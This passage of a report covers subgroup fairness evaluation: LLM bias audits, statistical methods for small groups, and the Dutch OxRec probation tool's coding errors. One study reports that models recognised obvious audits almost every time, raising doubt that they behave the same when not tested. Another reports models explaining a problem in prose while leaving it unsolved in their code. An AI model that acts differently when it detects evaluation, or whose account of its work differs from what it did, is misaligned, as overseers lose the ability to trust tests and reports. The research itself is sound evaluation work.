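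Reporting guidelines have begun to cover fairness. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for reporting clinical prediction studies, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge them. According to Altamirano and colleagues, both make only high-level recommendations about subgroup analyses, without specifying how to evaluate fairness or which measures to calculate for each group. An author could follow such advice by publishing only an AUC for men and another for women. Walston and colleagues point out that regulatory approval in the United States or Europe shows that a product works for its intended use, but not that it works equally well for particular groups.

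### Language models in sensitive decisions

Developers of general AI models also tend to publish single scores. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examine about 100,000 published results and criticise the usual format, which lists a model, a benchmark and a score, because most benchmarks contain parts of different difficulty. However, researchers who test language models on decisions about people often examine results by group.

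*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) summarises two such evaluations. Mallari and colleagues asked generative models to predict recidivism. The models generally did worse than both people and traditional statistical models, and prompts meant to reduce bias sometimes had unintended effects. Lee and colleagues compared accuracy and group disparities in predictions of housing placements. They found that further training on summaries of outreach workers' notes could raise accuracy and reduce disparities.

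Other researchers give a model the same case several times and change only the person's apparent identity. They choose the identities themselves, so they don't need demographic records. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 responses from 11 models about emergency calls. Bias appeared when the seriousness of the incident was unclear and largely disappeared when the call made the priority obvious. It was largest for religious appearance, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was stronger in Mandarin and racial bias in English, so a single average across languages would have hidden these differences.

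Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference. Their method detected artificial disparities they had planted, so the null result is not simply a failure of measurement. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also identified obvious audits almost every time, so it is unclear whether they would behave the same way in ordinary use.

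These two studies involved different decisions and different signals of identity, so both could be right. Vohra and Ravikiran mainly argue that the design of an audit can affect its conclusion more than the model's demographic bias does. They started from an earlier test on charitable aid, in which the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

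In *Judging by Appearances*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) paired the facts of Indian bail cases with Illinois mugshots of Black men, white men, Black women and white women, then asked four small models that handle both text and images whether to grant bail. The models performed poorly for several of these groups. On average, they were highly confident in about 68% of the cases where they denied bail but the judge had granted it. Every case appeared with faces from all four groups, so the facts of the cases cannot explain differences between the groups. Because the pairings were artificial, the results do not show how the models would treat real defendants in India or Illinois.

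Tests with otherwise identical cases can show only whether a name or a face changes a decision. A model that ignores both can still wrongly flag one group more often, as the regressions without race did in Broward County. To detect this difference, researchers have to compare the model's decisions with what happened to real people.

Language models also write the code for conventional risk models. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, health care and employment. In the child welfare task, an agency wants to know how likely a child is to come to its attention again if it takes no action. Its records include children it investigated and helped, and the help may have lowered their recorded risk. Under certain assumptions, a developer can avoid this problem by training only on cases where the agency did not intervene.

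Zhang and Coston tested six models in August 2026. Without guidance, none of them solved the problem for child welfare or health care. Five newer models solved it in 23% of their child welfare responses and 2% of their health care responses. In 57% of the child welfare responses, they acknowledged the problem in their explanation but did not solve it in their code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses were correct.

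Zhang and Coston graded code, so they report no results by group. The mistake could still create a gap between groups. If an agency had helped one group's children more often, a model that ignored this help would underestimate those children's risk without it. Comparing the groups on the same records would not reveal the error, because the labels already include the effect of the help.

### Explanations for the missing results

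Researchers often lack demographic data. Carey reports in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that Paul Yi and colleagues found little information on race or ethnicity in 23 public collections of chest X-rays. In the review of heart disease and COVID-19 papers, seven of the 12 COVID-19 studies of general populations did not consider race or ethnicity. Three of the seven teams blamed a lack of diverse data, one assumed that everyone was white, and three gave no reason. But missing data cannot explain most of the gap in radiology, where 315 studies gave patient numbers by group without reporting performance by group.

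Privacy law does little to explain why studies leave out results by subgroup. European law places special restrictions on data about racial or ethnic origin, but researchers have developed ways to audit models without such data. Those restrictions don't cover sex or age, yet only 59 of the 366 radiology studies that recorded patients' sex reported performance by sex.

Small samples are a more serious obstacle. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a tuberculosis test's sensitivity with reasonable precision takes about 1,400 patients of each sex, if the sensitivity is near 90% and 10% of the patients have the disease. By their calculation, 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small. Tolan and colleagues left out 37 Europeans from outside Spain because changing one person's result would have drastically altered the group's figures.

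Results for a small group are still worth publishing with a wide confidence interval. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used data on 45,602 women, gives results by age, ethnicity, deprivation and other characteristics, although 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. For women with no recorded ethnicity, the sensitivity of screening was 6 percentage points lower with AI than without it, but the confidence interval ran from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. That result is inconclusive by itself, but other researchers can combine it with results from other studies. They cannot do this if a study leaves out either the results or the group sizes, as happened in 27 radiology studies that gave performance by age.

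Professional habit probably also affects what studies report. Two-thirds of the Dutch public health studies described their sampling and missing data in at least moderate detail, which biomedical journals have long expected, but none reported errors by group. Reviews reinforce such habits. Travaini and colleagues and Kozhevnikova and colleagues both selected a paper's best model by overall performance, so they would have excluded a slightly less accurate model with smaller gaps between groups. The evidence is indirect because none of the reviews examined what journal referees asked for.

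### Whether a methods paper needs a fairness audit

Researchers can reasonably defend publishing only overall accuracy. A paper may compare two algorithms on old data without proposing that anyone use either. Whether a gap between groups matters depends on the threshold, the decision and the people affected, and a statistician may know none of these. Only two of the 35 Dutch models were in use. A fairness audit of the others might have revealed little about how an eventual product would treat people, and could have given false reassurance.

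The defence is weaker when the authors recommend a model. As the Georgia contest showed, models can be about equally accurate but differ in which groups their errors affect, and the authors are usually the only people with the data to check for this. A table of error rates by sex and age at one or two thresholds would let readers see whether a fairness audit is needed. Authors who cannot choose a threshold could publish each person's score and outcome, with identifying details removed, so that others can choose one.

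Besides comparing methods, Travaini and colleagues wanted to help criminal justice professionals use these predictions routinely. For that purpose, the doubled false positive rate for foreigners in Catalonia was at least as relevant as the AUC of 0.71. The radiology studies can't be defended as mere comparisons of methods either, because the researchers tested products that companies already sell to hospitals.

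## What subgroup results can and cannot show, 2024 to 2026

Results for each group let readers look for gaps, but a gap in a test can be due to chance. Even a real gap is not always caused by the model.

### Sample size

A false positive rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points if it is measured on 50 people, and about 3 points if it is measured on 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The gap between two groups' rates includes the uncertainty of both, so with 50 people in each group, its margin is about 18 points.

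*KAISEN* notes that a comparison of true positive rates depends on how many people in the smaller group have the outcome. If 10% of a group of 500 patients have a disease, the group's true positive rate is based on only 50 people.

Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients from US hospitals. It includes 2,689 women. Of these, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Splitting the patients by race, sex and age gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 people.

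Counting records instead of people can also exaggerate the evidence. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems that used 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated each recording as independent, race and sex together seemed to affect error rates beyond their separate effects. After they averaged each speaker's recordings, the separate effects remained but the evidence for an extra combined effect disappeared.

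Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence of a disadvantage. Suppose that a model rejects half of all applicants. By chance alone, it would reject everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time, so that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Significance would require at least 15 rejections in a group of 20, or at least 59 in a group of 100.

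A statistical test can miss a large gap when a group is small. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected an artificial gap of 15 percentage points in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 people, but in only 9% when it had five. For a group that small, a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no gap.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% significance level, tests will flag on average one in 20 groups that have no real gap. With 20 independent tests of such groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

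The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 58 groups, a p-value would have to be below 0.0009 instead of 0.05. This makes false alarms rare, but it also means that real gaps in small groups are rarely detected.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to groups as follows:

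1. Sort the p-values of all the groups from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 1/m of the chosen limit, the second with 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of groups.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its cutoff, and flag that group and every group before it.

For example, with ten groups and a limit of 10%, the first four cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If the four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.024 and 0.09, and the rest are above 0.10, the procedure flags three groups. A Bonferroni correction at the same level would flag one, and testing without a correction would flag four.

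In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès set the same 10% limit when they examined COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 groups by race, sex and age. Some gap was almost certain to appear among so many groups, so they looked only for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate. They use a stricter standard to certify that a model works adequately for a group, because they consider wrongly certifying a model more harmful than wrongly flagging one.

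### Significance tests on the Georgia parole data

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, by Animesh Joshi, uses the parole data from the US Justice Department's contest. Joshi split the data into 250 parts and tested four types of model on each part after training them on the others. The table shows gaps in percentage points. (Joshi treats staying out of trouble as the positive outcome, so the paper's "false negative rate" is the false positive rate here.)

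| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate, Black minus white | Reoffending among low-rated people, Black minus white | Accuracy, white minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.6% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 71.5% | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Random forest | 72.2% | 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 73.7% | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Joshi reports all these gaps as statistically significant. The models wrongly flagged Black people more often, which Joshi counts as bias against them. But among people with low ratings, white people reoffended less often than Black people, which Joshi counts as bias against white people.

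The tests also overstate the certainty of the smallest gaps. For the accuracy gap of 0.7 points, Joshi reports a test statistic of 14, when about 2 is enough for significance. Joshi also reports using 250,000 records, but the paper's tables add up to about 25,750 people. A standard comparison of two proportions with that many people gives a statistic of about 1.3, so the accuracy gap could easily be due to chance. Splitting the same people into 250 parts does not add evidence. The gaps in false positive rates, however, are large enough to pass the standard test.

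### Borrowing information from related groups

Six Hispanic women over 80 are too few for a useful estimate, but the test set also includes other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. Several newer methods use results for these related groups to improve the estimate.

One of the simpler methods, empirical Bayes, moves each group's raw result towards the overall average, and moves small groups further. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 20% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by about 5 points. A group of 10 people with a raw rate of 50% would get an estimate of about 24%, because chance could easily explain most of the difference. A group of 1,000 with the same raw rate would get 48%.

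The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues predicts each group's result from its race, sex and age, and from other facts such as how often its members had recently been in hospital. It also includes a separate term for each group, so it can reproduce the raw results if the data support them. A penalty on the size of the terms pulls the estimates towards a common value, and testing on held-out data determines the strength of the penalty.

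To measure the gain, Herlihy and colleagues trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so they knew the true results for each group, and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. It also narrowed the confidence intervals by up to 20%, and they still contained the true value at least as often as they should. Empirical Bayes was similarly accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate its confidence intervals.

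The researchers found no detectable differences in false negative rates between groups, but the intervals remained wide. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model missed equal shares of patients in every group.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates from the data how much results vary by each attribute and combination of attributes, and uses this to determine how far to adjust each group's result. It can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same model. A hospital, for example, would need to share only its average result and number of patients for each group, not individual records.

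Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. They trained the model on census data from California and evaluated it by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the raw estimates, and it improved them in all but two places. For speech recognition, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding data from even one other organisation improved the estimates.

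These methods can also hide a real gap. If the false positive rate in the group of 10 really were 50%, an estimate of 24% would hide most of the problem. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and call it extremely important to examine confidence intervals as well. The danger is greatest when a gap appears only in a combination of attributes. In the earlier example, a tool wrongly flagged Black men and white women four times as often as others, but the rates by race and by sex were equal. Drawing on results for related groups would therefore make the gap look smaller.

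### Gaps that come from the mix of cases

More data would not settle every question about a gap. Stephen Pfohl and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups. Their argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the data represent the population, that the labels are correct, and that accurate predictions serve everyone's interests.
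2. Assume also that the model predicts as well as its inputs allow, so that each person's score equals the true outcome rate among people with the same inputs.
3. Some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', and groups often contain different shares of these people, for example because poverty affects one group's health more.
4. Average performance will therefore differ between the groups, even though the model has made the best use of the information about everyone.

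Suppose everyone has either a 10% or a 50% risk of reoffending, and the model correctly identifies each person's risk. It rates people with a 10% risk as low risk and is right 90% of the time. It rates people with a 50% risk as high risk and is right half the time, and no other rating would be right more often. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk | 900 | 500 |
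| People at 50% risk | 100 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 36% |
| False negative rate | 64% | 17% |

The model makes the same prediction for two people with the same risk, regardless of group. The 16-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from the larger share of hard cases in group B. With the same inputs, a developer could close the gap only by making worse predictions for group A.

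Groups can differ in the risks that the same inputs imply, as well as in their mix of cases. For example, a symptom may indicate one disease in young people and another in old people. A model that ignores group membership will then make avoidable mistakes, and adjusting for the mix of inputs will not explain the resulting gap between groups.

### Checking whether the mix explains a gap

Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing an adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one. To check group B, an evaluator takes the whole population and gives more weight to people who resemble group B's members, until half of the weighted population is at 50% risk. The model's accuracy in this weighted population is 70%, the same as in group B, so the mix of risk levels explains the gap. If accuracy in group B were 65%, the other 5 points would need a different explanation.

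The comparison works as a test of *conditional independence*. It asks whether group membership still matters among people who are alike in some other respect. The evaluator chooses that respect:

- Among people with the same inputs, a remaining difference means that group membership carries information about the outcome that the inputs lack, provided that the model does not use group membership itself.
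- Among people with the same score, a remaining difference means that the score corresponds to different outcome rates in different groups.
- Among people with the same outcome, there should be no difference if the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both, again provided that the model does not use group membership.

The right choice depends on why the groups differ, which the evaluator has to know or assume. Pfohl and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state their causal assumptions.

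The researchers tested the method on California census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. For a model predicting income, differences in the mix of inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups. For a model predicting enrolment in public health insurance, they generally did not, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

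A bad model can also pass these tests. Suppose that a symptom is common in group B but rare overall, and that the developer had too few examples of it to train the model well. The model will make poor predictions for everyone with the symptom, in both groups. The gap between the groups disappears after adjusting for the symptom, so an evaluator might attribute it to the mix of cases, even though more training data would fix the problem.

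### Data that leave people out

Selection bias, as in records that cover only released defendants, is harder to deal with. The best model for the selected people will also be right for everyone else if selection depends only on the model's inputs, but not if selection depends on both the outcome and the group.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated such a case. Their data included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups. Of people with the outcome, it included only 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. Among people with a true risk of 50%, the recorded outcome rate would then be 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that learned these rates would understate risk in both groups, especially the second. But its scores would look perfectly calibrated on the selected data, and the adjusted comparisons would show no problem. An evaluator can discover the problem only by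 learning how people came to be in the dataset.

### Why an explained gap can still matter

A gap between groups can harm people even when it has an innocent explanation. In the example above, the model wrongly flags 250 people in group B and 50 in group A. If a flag leads to detention, those 250 people lose their freedom whether the cause is a faulty model or the mix of cases. Herlihy and colleagues write that when a speech recognition system does worse for one group because that group's recordings are noisier, the cause "does not lessen the harm", though it suggests a remedy, such as software that removes the noise.

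The variables used for adjustment may also reflect injustice. For example, if heavier policing has given one group longer arrest records, comparing only people with equal numbers of arrests will show a smaller gap, because the effect of the policing is counted as a difference in the groups' mix of cases.

Pfohl and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not hold. They also write that even accurate models can worsen disparities, and that what matters is how decisions based on a model affect people. Their method is most useful for choosing a remedy. If a gap comes from the mix of cases, retraining the model on the same inputs will not help, but better information about the people at 50% risk might. If the gap remains after adjustment, the developer has more reason to look for a fault in the model.

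### Measures that disagree

Conclusions also depend on the choice of measure, since some measures must disagree when base rates differ between groups. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a single number for this disagreement, the *Fairness Disagreement Index*. The index averages the differences between every pair of measures in how they score and rank the groups. Zero means perfect agreement, and there is no fixed maximum. Two face recognition models scored between 0.99 and 1.14 at various thresholds, which Alsayed describes as substantial disagreement.

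These scores are weak evidence of disagreement. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographic traits. The index also seems to treat high accuracy and high error as equivalent. In the paper's example, accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the fourth while both error rates rise, so the later groups fare worse on all three measures. Yet the formula gives an index of 0.91 for those figures. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers, so that a high number is bad on every measure, reduces the index to 0.02.

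In Alsayed's results, raising the threshold made the software accept fewer pairs of photographs as a match. The gap between groups in false positive rates shrank towards zero, while the gap in false negative rates grew. An evaluator who looked only at false positives could have concluded that a stricter threshold made the system fair.

### Audits with incomplete demographic data

Many organisations do not know the race or sex of everyone they assess. Suppose 100 people in a group did not reoffend, but an agency recorded the race of only 80 of them, and its tool flagged 24 of the 80. The published false positive rate would be 30%. The true rate could be as low as 24%, if the tool flagged none of the other 20, or as high as 44%, if it flagged all of them.

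In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that compare an ordinary model with four methods for reducing bias and recommend one of the five. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning an audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, so the 37.3% figure does not show that missing labels make audits unreliable.

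The rerun also changed which people were in the sample, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. More importantly, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for training and adjusting the models, and always used complete labels for the evaluation. The study therefore shows only that an audit's recommendation may be unstable even with complete data, not that an agency can measure a gap without demographic data.

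Tomar also found that narrowing one gap can leave people worse off. Setting separate thresholds to equalize error rates reduced the gaps between groups defined by both race and sex, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off group. Tomar calls this *levelling down*. Reporting only the smaller gap would make the result look like an improvement.

### What a careful report contains

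*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* and Tomar both list what evaluators should publish. Together with the other evidence, their lists suggest the following contents:

- The number of people behind every rate, how many have no recorded group, and which groups the evaluator merged or left out.
- The raw gap for each group with a confidence interval, and the smallest gap that the test could reliably have detected.
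- The number of groups and measures tested, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
- Any smoothed or adjusted estimates next to the raw ones, with the reasons for choosing the adjusting variables.
- How people entered the dataset, and whose outcomes are missing.
- For any attempt to reduce a gap, the change in accuracy for each group, and whether the result holds when the evaluator repeats the analysis.

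The table shows how part of such a report might look for three invented groups. The last column gives the smallest difference from group A that a test would detect about 80% of the time.

| Group | Did not reoffend | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 180 | 18% | 16% to 21% | – |
| B | 400 | 120 | 30% | 26% to 35% | About 7 points |
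| C | 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% | About 25 points |

Groups B and C have the same false positive rate, but only group B's is clearly higher than group A's. For group C, the evaluator could collect more data or combine several years of results. If neither is possible, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the decision is made, including which inputs the model uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and what officials do in practice.

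## Checking tools in use: the Dutch probation algorithm and the duty to test, 2018 to 2026

Results by group show how a model performed when its evaluators tested it. An agency that adopts the model must build it into its own software and apply it to its own clients, and either step can introduce new errors. Dutch probation officers used a risk tool called OxRec for about seven years before inspectors found that the software had never calculated its scores correctly.

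### How OxRec reached Dutch probation

OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years, with separate figures for any offence and violent offences. Researchers at the University of Oxford published it in 2016. To give each characteristic, such as age, sex or drug misuse, a weight, they fitted a regression to the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The tool adds up a person's weights and converts the total into a probability. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics and also assigns a risk category. For any reoffending, medium risk starts at 30% and high risk at 50%. For violent reoffending, the thresholds are 10% and 30%.

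Before adopting OxRec in 2018, the Dutch probation service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.68 to 0.69, compared with 0.76 in a Swedish test. The scores also greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled them all down until the average matched the actual rate.

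Fazel and colleagues, who include two of the tool's developers, describe the resulting calibration as good. They consider the Dutch AUC a probable minimum, because old records lacked some inputs and the researchers had to use substitutes, while probation officers would have more accurate information.

The probation service required its officers to use OxRec when advising prosecutors and courts. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

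### The swapped formulas

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security compared the service's code with the published formulas. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), it reports three errors that had been in the software since 2018:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other formula on prisoners.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. The swap cancelled out this error, because these people then got the prisoners' formula after all.
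- For any reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The swap mattered because the two groups reoffend at different rates. Nearly half of Dutch former prisoners are back in contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026). The software therefore made longer-serving prisoners look safer than the correct formula would, and people outside prison look more dangerous. The error in the drug weight was much smaller and would lower a correct risk of 40% by about two percentage points.

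The software also had no input for serious mental illness, such as psychosis, although the original model did. The Dutch test data did not record such illnesses, so the developers had calculated every score as if nobody had one. The service kept that assumption when it scored individuals, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low.

To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate listed about 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs and calculated each score twice, once correctly and once as the service's software did.

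| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the score was too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average error when the score was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), describes this as a wrong risk assessment in "approximately a quarter" of recommendations. The figure in the full report is 21% of possible input combinations, not of recommendations. The simulation gives profiles that almost never occur the same weight as common ones, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

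The same problem affects the finding that OxRec mostly underestimated risk. Scores for any reoffending were too low in 75% of the combinations. But the swap raised the scores of people who had not been in prison, and the service assesses many suspects and people with community sentences. If there were enough of them relative to longer-serving prisoners, most of the real errors would have been overestimates. The evidence of underestimation is stronger for people with serious mental illness, because the software left out a factor that should have raised their scores.

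### A Swedish model for Dutch suspects

The developers had also built OxRec for a different population, a problem that correct software would not have fixed. They trained it on prisoners in Sweden, but Dutch officers also used it for suspects who had not been convicted. The people in the Dutch test had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less.

The service had also changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. If these activities relate to reoffending differently than paid work does, the Swedish weight for employment will be wrong for some people.

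Scaling every score down by the same factor corrected the average but left the weights unchanged. The Inspectorate points out that the service could have retrained the model on the data it had collected since 2018. The service did not do this and had no plans to test OxRec periodically.

The Inspectorate also examined three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It found no errors in how the software calculated their individual scores, but it found no evidence that anyone had tested two of the tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on Dutch offenders.

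### Neighbourhood and income

The third failure was legal as well as statistical, and concerned OxRec's use of a person's income and a score for how deprived their neighbourhood is. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas.

The government rejected the criticism that August. In *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), the minister, Dekker, answered that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity, and made predictions more reliable. His answer did not address Van Dijck's point, because a measure of socio-economic status can also be a proxy for ethnicity.

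The developers made a more detailed case. Fazel and colleagues argue that:

- Neighbourhood has little influence, since each step up a ten-step scale of deprivation multiplies the rate of reoffending by only 1.03, compared with 1.5 for a drug use disorder.
- Adjusting for immigrant status did not change this figure in the Swedish data, so neighbourhood was not simply standing in for it.
- Without a tool, officials might make less accurate and more biased decisions.
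- Including neighbourhood could draw attention to deprivation and encourage programmes to reduce it.

The first argument is weaker when comparing people at opposite ends of the scale. The nine steps from the least to the most deprived areas multiply the rate by about 1.3, so a 9% risk becomes about 12%. For violent reoffending, that increase moves a person from low to medium risk.

Fazel and colleagues also argue that ethnic minorities are a large part of the Dutch sample, so any systematic error for them could show up in the overall calibration. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people each score 40%, and 44% of the 600 without a migration background reoffend, compared with 34% of the 400 with one. Then 400 of the 1,000 reoffend, so the score looks calibrated even though it overestimates the risk for people with a migration background by six percentage points.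 Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that testing calibration by ethnicity would settle the question, but they report no such test.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both inputs as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use them only if they substantially improve the tool, no reasonable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The agency must also monitor the tool continuously. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and concluded that its use of the two inputs was prohibited.

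If the neighbourhood score barely affects the result, as the developers argue in their main defence, it is unlikely to improve predictions enough to justify its use. The probation service had also described the score's impact as minimal. Nobody had tested how accurate OxRec would be without the two inputs.

Retraining could make the proxy problem worse. The original model included migration background, so its weight for neighbourhood reflects differences between people with the same background. The Dutch version gives everyone the same value for migration background and keeps the other weights unchanged. A model retrained without migration background might shift some of that variable's effect to neighbourhood and income. The Swedish results suggest that the shift to neighbourhood would be small, but Dutch cities may differ.

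### What a check by group would have caught

By about 2021, the service could have compared its first scores with what people did over the following two years. The table shows what this comparison would have revealed if done separately for each group.

| Problem | Would the check have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Yes, by comparing prisoners with other people |
| Wrong weight for drug misuse | Probably, with several thousand cases |
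| No input for serious mental illness | Only with diagnoses from other records |
| Weights from Swedish prisoners | Yes, if they caused large errors for a recorded group |
| Neighbourhood and income | Partly, and only with data on migration background |

A calibration check on both groups combined could have missed the swap. Suppose 48% of prisoners and 34% of other people reoffend, and the scores are five points too low for prisoners and six points too high for the others. With equal numbers in each group, the average score would be 41.5% and the actual rate 41%, so the tool would look almost perfectly calibrated. Comparing AUCs within each group would probably not have revealed the swap either. If the two formulas differ mainly in their starting level of risk, swapping them hardly changes the order of people within a group.

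The service assessed enough people each year to give adequate samples for the larger groups. A gap would not have shown its cause, since supervision can also reduce reoffending among people with high scores, but it would have been a reason to inspect the code. An even simpler test would have been to enter a few invented cases before launch and compare the results with the published formula. This would have found the swap.

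Even a good test result would not have justified using neighbourhood and income, because a score can be calibrated for every ethnic group and still use a proxy for ethnicity that the law allows only when it is necessary.

The developers had plotted predicted against actual reoffending for both released prisoners and people on probation, but they used the correct formulas. The Inspectorate found no periodic validation and no attempt to measure discrimination after 2018. Its own investigation did not do this testing either, because the simulation compared two versions of the formula with each other, not with actual reoffending.

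### Officers' judgement and the pause

The probation service says that its officers decide and that OxRec is only a "mirror" for their judgement. Officers can depart from the score if they give reasons. In 2023 and 2024, their final assessment matched the score in 78% of cases. This does not show how often the score changed their minds, because an officer may have reached the same conclusion without it.

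Other evidence suggests that OxRec influenced decisions. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, and suggested that they might adjust it when the score was only a point or two below the next category. Officers saw the score immediately before entering their final assessment. Some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said OxRec could be decisive in doubtful cases. The results also reached the courts, and the Inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments.

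The Inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec, whose scores it knew to be unreliable, until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, explained that officers first needed new working arrangements.

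During the pause, officers assess risk without OxRec and ask colleagues to review their advice. The justice ministry plans to bring the tool back after the service verifies the software and makes the other improvements, according to its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026).

The ministry also wrote that nobody can establish afterwards whether the errors changed any advice, because human judgement cannot be reconstructed. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that Jessica Westerik, the director of the probation service, could not rule out that people had been released too early or given longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. When a member of parliament asked about proven cases of wrongly harsher punishment, Van Bruggen answered in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)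 aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that there were none, which is weak reassurance if nobody can trace the effects of the errors.

If the probation service still has the inputs, it could recalculate past scores, count how many people were in the wrong category, and compare the original and corrected scores with recorded reoffending. The count would replace the simulated 21% with a figure for real people.

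Van Bruggen said the service would remove neighbourhood or income only if its review found unjustified discrimination. He expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. The government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed in February 2026, lists the tool as "in development" and its Dutch validation as being repeated.

### PATTERN and the duty to test every year

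In 2018, the year Dutch probation adopted OxRec, the US Congress made testing a legal duty. The First Step Act required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment system for federal prisoners, which became PATTERN. A prisoner's PATTERN score affects whether they can use credits from rehabilitation programmes to leave prison earlier.

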